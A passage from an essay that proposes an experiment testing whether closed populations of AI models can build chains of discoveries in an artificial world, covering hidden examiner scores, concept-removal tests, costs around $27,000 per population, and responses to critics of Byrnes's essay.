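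Every few days, outside examiners would ask each population to predict the behaviour of structures it had not seen. They would keep the results secret from the population, because its members could use the scores to work out which ideas were worth pursuing. In the discussion of his essay, Byrnes made a similar point about an AI mathematics system that used a program called Lean to check its proofs, whereas human mathematicians made progress for centuries without such a program.

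To test whether later ideas built on earlier ones, which exam scores alone wouldn't show, the researchers could remove one early concept and everything that explained it from a copy of the frozen population's library, then ask new members to solve recent problems. If the new members did just as well without the concept, the later work hadn't depended on it. If they failed until they reinvented it, at least one later discovery had depended on an earlier one. Repeating the test would give a rough measure of how long the chains of discoveries had become and whether they were still growing. For the updating population, the researchers would have to use weights from before the concept was discovered, because the current weights might still contain it.

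The test would be affordable. A population of 100 members, each writing 100 tokens a second for 30 days, would produce about 26 billion tokens. At the per-token cost of a TTT-Discover run, including training, each population would cost about $27,000. Each member would write 260 million tokens, which would take a person about five years to read at Amodei's rate of a million tokens a week.

Some readers of Byrnes's essay objected that people also need outside information, and that babies shut in a room for a hundred years would never learn to talk. This objection is fair if the room is empty. The artificial world avoids the problem because every population can do experiments there, and the starting weights supply the education. But the populations must not receive new ideas from people.

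Present results fall well short of this. TTT-Discover trains for 50 rounds on one problem, using a scoring program that people wrote, and is designed to solve that problem rather than to apply what it learned to the next one. The frozen students in Laskin's games learned from teachers that had already found the best way to play. Even a system that solved hundreds of famous open problems would leave the main question unanswered if people had posed the problems and existing concepts were enough to solve them.

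The first attempt might also tell the researchers little because every population stops progressing after a few days. Byrnes expects language models to get stuck in a closed population even if they train on their own output. If every population does stall, the researchers should simplify the world until at least one can keep going. They could then make the world harder again in small steps and see which population stalls first.
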